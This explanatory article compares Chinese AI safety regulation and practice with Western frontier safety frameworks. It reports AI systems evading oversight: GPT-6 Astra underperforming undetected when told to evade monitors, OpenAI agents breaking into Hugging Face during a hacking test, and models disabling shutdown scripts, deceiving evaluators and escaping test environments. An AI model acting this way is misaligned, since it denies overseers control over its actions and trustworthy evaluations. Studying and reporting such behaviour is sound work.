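# How Chinese AI Developers' Safety Practices Differ from Western Frameworks, and Why the Comparison Is Contested

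## The developers and the Western frameworks they are compared with

Companies that build advanced AI models try to keep them from causing harm by testing them, training them to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use them and publishing some account of the results. Chinese companies do this mainly under binding state rules on what public AI services may produce, while the leading American companies do it mainly under policies they write themselves, which laws in Europe and a few American states have begun to reinforce. Western critics often judge Chinese companies by the Western policies, and people in the Chinese industry have objected to that standard.

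In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders told the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Chinese companies were mitigating the risks of AI in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a Malaysian reprint of the article, added that Chinese developers were about to release major new models before the Lunar New Year and that their models had come closer to their American rivals than ever before. The narrowing gap makes the dispute more important, because a model near the top of the field may have dangerous abilities wherever its developer is based.

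### The Chinese developers and the bodies around them

The dispute concerns a fairly small group of companies that build large general-purpose models. The best of these are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

| Developer | What the company is | Main AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Owner of the video apps Douyin and TikTok | Doubao, Seed |
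| Tencent | Owner of the messaging app WeChat, and a games publisher | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Operator of China's best-known search engine | Ernie |
| DeepSeek | AI laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up in Beijing | Kimi |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | Start-up in Shanghai that also makes video and companion apps | MiniMax series |
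| StepFun | Start-up in Shanghai | Step |

Most of the Chinese developers release at least some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The large American developers mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers.

Several state and semi-official bodies shape what these companies do. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of generative AI services. TC260, the national cybersecurity standardisation committee, writes the technical standards for AI safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, tests models and brings AI companies together. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, builds its own models and studies the risks of models from other developers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, researches the risks of frontier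 models and reports in English on Chinese work to reduce them.

Among Chinese organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association looks most like a Western AI safety institute, the kind of government body that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up to study advanced AI. Its founders launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris and describe it as China's version of such an institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found only a partial likeness. The British and American institutes test models for abilities such as offensive hacking, while the Chinese association, as of June 2025, mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship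 to the state was unclear.

Three of the association's members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have tested models for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this testing is sometimes hard to judge. China therefore had people who worried about catastrophic risks and institutions able to test for them, but the association itself placed no binding safety requirement on any developer.

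### How a frontier safety framework works

The Western side of the comparison is based on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks several times or rewritten them. Anthropic (2026) dates its version 3.3 to 26 May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using thresholds it had published in April 2025.

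The frameworks all share the same basic method. The developer names a harm, sets a capability threshold, tests for it, applies safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. There must be a credible account of how someone, or the model itself, would cause damage on that scale. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five conditions: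 biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. Most of what users complain about in chatbots does not meet these conditions, and OpenAI handles it under other policies.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat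 from start to finish through connected equipment without human help. For self-improvement, High means that the model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means full automation of AI research, and one sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can help with severe harm or act outside human control. They try to elicit as much from the model as a determined attacker could. OpenAI's testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI runs automated tests first and decides in advance what score on each would be a warning sign. If the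 results call for it, the company adds slower work such as laboratory studies, outside assessments or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to elicit abilities from a finished model.

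OpenAI plans safeguards, the measures that keep a capability from causing harm, against both malicious users and misaligned models. To counter malicious users, the company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, even when someone tries a jailbreak, an input designed to get past the safeguards. It can also monitor for misuse or give access only to people it trusts. A misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its developer intended, might act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct, which the field calls loss of control. To guard against this, the company can restrict what the model has access to, monitor what it does, and gather evidence that it follows instructions. Both kinds of protection also depend on ordinary security, because a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without most of the safeguards.

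The decision comes last. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

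These steps all take place inside the company. Outsiders see the result mainly through the system card, a report on a specific model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold for the first time. Its framework counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

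On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent. This fits the framework, under which work on safeguards starts as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

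A second cause was a security breach in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work consumed.

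OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the company. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

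OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, with limits. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted "honeypots", targets meant to tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards disabled for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The public version, released on 3 September, had extra checks that OpenAI expected to interfere with some legitimate work.

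Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but would not name them. It planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had already sorted users by trust before Astra. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, security professionals could get help with less friction, but even they could not use it to create malware or test systems without authorisation.

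The case shows what a framework can do, because OpenAI had described a dangerous ability in advance, found it in a model, slowed its own work, and told the public which tests had settled the matter. It also published unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, a caveat that applies to the honeypot result.

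The case also shows how much depends on OpenAI's own judgement. In the 2025 text, the company called for a halt until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, and said it expected to revise the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August it had not yet made the revision. Two weeks later it designated Astra under the old wording, and in the meantime some training and testing of the model had continued under stricter controls. Whether that satisfied the clause on halting depends on when OpenAI considered the new standard specified, which only OpenAI knows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lays out a fuller scheme for the whole life of a model, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

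### "Western" is not one standard

A Chinese developer could choose from several Western approaches, of which Anthropic's has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with required protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that loosened this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

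Later updates shifted some of the checking to people outside Anthropic's management. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external review of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. In the same month, Anthropic tightened the definition of its threshold for AI research because readers had found it ambiguous. The threshold is now met when AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, and a doubling of researchers' productivity does not count. One of these definitions could be met years before the other.

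Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added another tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, called the update an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

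The differences grow when other companies are included. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies and finds that all of them provide for accountability and updates. Nine cover how often the company tests, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven deal with how testers should draw out a model's full ability. A critic who faults a Chinese company for having no halting condition is therefore applying a standard that four of these twelve policies do not meet.

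METR's list of twelve companies also includes two from outside the West, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu had promised such a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. "Western" in this debate is therefore shorthand for a type of document that American companies invented and companies elsewhere have adopted.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

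These frameworks began as voluntary promises and remain mostly voluntary. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" in the post that introduced version 3.0. No regulator approved OpenAI's definition of Critical or decided that Astra had reached it.

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including companies based in China. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply.

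California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The act sets no capability threshold of its own and instead holds each company to the commitments it wrote for itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. GovAI describes the companies' own safety documents as a foundation for the California, New York and European rules.

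The overlap has led OpenAI to maintain two frameworks that cover different risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its duties under the Californian law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal decisions and goes beyond the law in places. However, the Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

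The US federal government has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The Indian newspaper Mint observed in September 2026 that the Chinese government imposes a number of safeguards itself rather than relying on companies to volunteer them. A comparison can favour China on this one point if the rules being compared address the same dangers.

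### Five questions for a comparison

The statement that a company is "behind on safety" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another. A comparison can ask:

1. What does the law require of the developer? For Astra, this means mainly the European and Californian duties.
2. What has the developer promised beyond that? OpenAI had promised to withhold a Critical model until it had adequate safeguards.
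3. What does the developer do? OpenAI paused some training, tightened its security and held back the strongest hacking tools from most users.
4. What does it publish? OpenAI released its thresholds, a selection of test results and a system card, and kept the names of its privileged testers to itself.
5. How does the model behave when someone tests it? Here the evidence is a refusal rate or a count of attempted break-ins, and it is strongest when the tester is independent of the developer.

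Outsiders can look up what the law requires, what a developer has promised and what it has published. They can also test a model's behaviour if they have access to it. A developer's private practices are the hardest to establish, because a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same from outside as one that does not test at all.

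## What safety means in Chinese and Western policy

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English separates the two, roughly as protection from accidents and protection from enemies, so a translator has to choose. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the official English translates the word as "Safety" in the document's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The American law firm Haynes Boone used "Security" for the title when it summarised the first edition in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

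Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" loses part of its meaning. To an English reader, "safety" suggests accidents, biased answers and perhaps rogue machines, but not the security of the state. In its 2026 framework, TC260 lists both hallucination and export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as *anquan* risks of AI. Few English speakers would call export controls a safety problem. "Security" suggests hackers and spies, which leaves out a model that invents facts or disables its own shutdown script with no enemy involved. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the double meaning makes the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security less distinct than in American policy.

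Chinese writers can specify the kind of *anquan* they mean by adding a modifier, as in *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *shuju anquan* (data security). The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on governing AI, contrasts AI *anquan* with these older fields. CAICT considers AI risks more varied, harder to test for and harder to manage with existing methods. The broad term "AI *anquan*" makes comparison difficult because it can cover at least four things.

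| What AI *anquan* can cover | Example of a failure | Place in American company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | A chatbot produces political material that the state prohibits | Outside their scope |
| Protection of users and data | A chatbot leaks personal information or encourages self-harm | Mostly left to other company policies |
| Cybersecurity | A thief copies a model's parameters, or a criminal uses a model to break into a network | Covered, both as protection of the model and as a dangerous capability |
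| Catastrophic risk | A model helps someone kill large numbers of people, or escapes human control | The main subject |

The categories overlap, since a large enough cyberattack is a catastrophe and instructions for a weapon are also prohibited content. It still helps to keep them apart, because China regulates AI safety strictly if "safety" means content security, but lightly if it means catastrophic risk.

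Some Chinese AI safety rules concern neither catastrophic risk nor censorship. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a column for the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, Samm Sacks writes that Chinese companies were worried about a new regulation on companion chatbots, which aims to prevent self-harm and suicide among users. Some companies removed their AI agents from app stores to be sure of complying. Sacks considers some Chinese rules of this kind stricter than their Western counterparts.

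### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Changes in official thinking are easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260's catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. None is binding.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from the Chinese government. In this version, TC260 described loss of control as a possibility for the distant future. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquired outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. TC260 also warned that AI could lower the barriers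 to making biological and chemical weapons.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that TC260 kept the structure and added finer classes of risk and a system for grading them. The substance changed more than the structure, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe three changes that bear on the comparison with Western frameworks:

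- On open-weight models, TC260 warned that a defect in a base model can spread to everything that people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks. They found the proposed remedy, better assessment of how defects spread, unsatisfying.
- On catastrophic misuse, TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material of this kind out of training data.
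- On loss of control, TC260 advised that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260 also made the 2024 scenario more specific. CNA reports that the revised version describes AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it gathers resources and seeks power. TC260 used "loss of control" for weapons knowledge as well, but there it means that people lose control of dangerous information, which can happen without the AI system doing anything unexpected.

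TC260's risk grades differ from a Western capability threshold because they depend on what people use a system for and how widely they use it, as well as on how intelligent it is. A very capable model that nobody outside the laboratory uses would rate low on scale of use. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, already applies during development.

TC260 presented version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, as TMTPost's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and shows signs of recursively improving itself. The committee calls for vigilance about whether AI will develop beyond what humans can foresee and control.

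The largest change is that TC260 now describes some of this behaviour as having already happened. Under the safety risks of models, it lists systems that take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. In a box, it cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July.

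TC260 classes models' deception of their testers as an "inherent" risk, meaning a flaw in the technology itself, alongside hallucination and bias. It classes AI's escape from human control as a "secondary" risk, meaning one that comes from AI's wider effects on society. Western writers often use "loss of control" for both, so a reader who looks only for that phrase would miss much of what TC260 says about deception.

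Version 3.0 also criticizes both open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, the company designs the safeguards alone, keeps the rules opaque and makes it hard for outsiders to audit them. This comparison suits an industry that mostly releases open weights, but the complaint about auditing is fair, as the case of Astra showed.

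Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that a person with little skill can now request a complex attack in ordinary language, and that an agent given a legitimate task may carry out an attack that no one asked for. These warnings are close to the concern behind OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, but TC260 sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, but its framework gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to continuing access during that time. American law does not provide such access either, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed it.

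Guidance can turn into rules quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Some parts take longer, however. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in 2025 that the country's first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

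### How Chinese bodies rank the risks

In a report published on 24 November 2025 and summarised by AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks that already appear in current systems ranked highest. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked as medium, because they are likely but less severe. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) ranked as "medium-low". CAICT considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

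The ranking depends on how CAICT weighs likelihood, whereas OpenAI does not rank a plausible severe harm lower for being improbable. Two institutions using these methods could agree on every fact about loss of control and still give it different priorities. CAICT's method would also now give a different result for some of the behaviour involved, because models have since escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. An AI that seizes power may still be a distant prospect.

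Other evidence suggests CAICT's attention to extreme risks has varied. Its November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This surprised the newsletter's writers because CAICT's president had stressed them in public. According to ChinAI, CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination.

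Three days after CAICT's report, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight that danger explicitly. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI.

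The most senior statement came in July 2026, in Xi Jinping's keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of commentaries on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, the terms TC260 uses for two of its three main classes of risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks on AI, if at all. She thinks Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a remote concern while Chinese models lagged behind, and has become more attentive as they approach the frontier.

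Arcesati is more cautious, finding it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. "Controllable" has long been a common term in Chinese AI policy, and officials have used it to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Lee similarly questions whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

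Officials below Xi have been more specific. In May 2026 the economic planning agency, the industry ministry and the CAC named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. CNA reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes, circumvent safety boundaries and attack real production systems. Concordia AI headlined its next briefing with the regulator's warnings about both loss of control and biological risks from AI. These warnings concern the model's own conduct rather than political content.

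That same month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used *anquan* with a different emphasis. According to Lee, Chen's essay in a CAC-affiliated journal identified six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen warned of hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and said a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership, tighter governance of online information and more domestic technology. Lee concludes that the people in China who work on frontier risk have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

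Those researchers do reach party officials, though. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance and sits on a United Nations advisory body, published an article in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper for party cadres. According to a summary by Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Zeng wrote that nobody should develop or deploy artificial superintelligence until they can guarantee that it is controllable. He also warned of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl and wanted humans to stay involved whenever AI improves itself. His expert advice conflicts with the ambitions of at least one Chinese company. Colville notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as goals.

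### A banned fact and a weapon

Which chatbot requests raise safety concerns depends on how safety is defined. For example, one user might ask how Taiwan became a democracy, and another might ask for help making a biological weapon.

| The model's answer | Judged by content security | Judged by catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explains Taiwan's democratisation | Failure | Not relevant |
| Denies that Taiwan democratised | Pass | Not relevant |
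| Gives effective help with the weapon | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses to help with the weapon | Pass | Pass |

In 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined a set of sample questions that its makers had marketed as a supplement to a new Chinese standard for generative AI. The set treated Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". When the group put one of the questions to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, the model answered that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan. This false answer is safe by the standard of content security. A Western frontier safety framework would not count it as a failure either, because censorship is outside its scope. The objection to it comes from a separate commitment to truthful and open information.

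The two definitions lead to the same result for the weapon but examine different things. A content test checks whether the text is acceptable, while a capability threshold concerns what the text enables someone to do. A paragraph that any textbook contains might therefore fail a strict content filter without bringing the model any closer to OpenAI's High level. A refusal doesn't show that the model is below the threshold either, because capability testers want to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

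A test that mixed the two kinds of request and published one refusal rate would therefore be almost impossible to interpret. If it had more questions about Taiwan than about weapons, a model that refused all the Taiwan questions and half the weapons questions would score better than a model that did the reverse.

### Shared risks and different priorities

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. TC260's 2026 text supports his view, since its account of models that deceive evaluators would fit easily into an American system card. Sacks makes a similar point about a September 2026 report on frontier risks by a body linked to the CAC. The report covers risks ranging from attacks on energy and health systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and she thinks a reader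 could easily take it for an American or European memo.

Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project in 2025 before he moved to Australia's institute, warned against this conclusion. He accepted that scientists on both sides should discuss catastrophic risks, but argued that key parts of what the Chinese state calls safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies because they make AI a tool for controlling what people can know. The standard he examined lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. It says developers should maintain at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Colville also cited the view that AI which helps authoritarian governments manipulate information is a catastrophic risk. On that view, a model that passes a Chinese content test may be adding to that risk.

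Colville's evidence is strong on what the standard contains and how it ranks risks, but weaker on how models behave, where it consists of a few questions to three chatbots. He also noted that ten of the 17 companies behind a Chinese AI safety pledge had contributed to the standard, and inferred that they understood the pledge in the same political sense. That does not follow, because a company can help write content rules and still be sincere about testing for dangerous capabilities. His article also predates versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, in which TC260 gave catastrophic risks much more attention.

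Tse and Colville are mostly describing different people. Tse is right about the experts, and the official texts of 2026 have moved closer to their views. Colville is right about the state's priorities in the rules it enforces, which affect developers most. As Lee observes, a Chinese company usually worries more about a political violation that could endanger its business now than about a future capability threshold. Chinese officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse says would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard covers the deception and sandbox escapes that TC260 describes, developers will have a legal reason to treat those risks as seriously as prohibited content.

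## What Chinese law requires of generative AI

A Chinese company needs the regulator's clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Most of its duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The filing procedure comes from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, and the labelling duty from the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for synthetic media. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that information control was a central goal of both older regulations and of the first draft of the Interim Measures.

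### The Interim Measures, article by article

Under Article 2, the measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, offering a model through a programming interface also counts as providing a service. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The measures therefore do not apply to a bank that builds a model for its own staff, or to a laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house.

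Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars services from producing prohibited content, including calls to subvert the state or split the country, material that harms the nation's image, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". It also covers matters familiar to European regulators, such as discrimination, intellectual property, privacy, people's physical and mental health, and the accuracy of answers. It does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons.

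Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content, much as a publisher is responsible for an article. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account, and it must keep records and report these cases.

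Articles 7 and 8 cover how models are developed. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get people's consent before training on their personal information, unless another law allows training without it. They must also try to make the training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label data by hand, providers must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work.

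Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase covers any general chatbot. The duty depends on whether the service could influence the public, and the article does not mention the model's size or abilities.

Article 19 requires a company under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, and to provide technical help. Officials who receive this information must keep trade secrets confidential. Regulators may therefore know a good deal about a model that the public never learns, which is one reason a lack of published information is weak evidence about what a company has done.

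Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. For penalties, Article 21 refers regulators to existing laws, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and sets no fine of its own. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, publish criticism or order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Some violations can also lead to police penalties or criminal prosecution.

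### The standard behind the filing

The Interim Measures require companies to prevent prohibited content but do not explain how a company can show that it has done so. TC260 supplied the method in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003. Its successor is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard.

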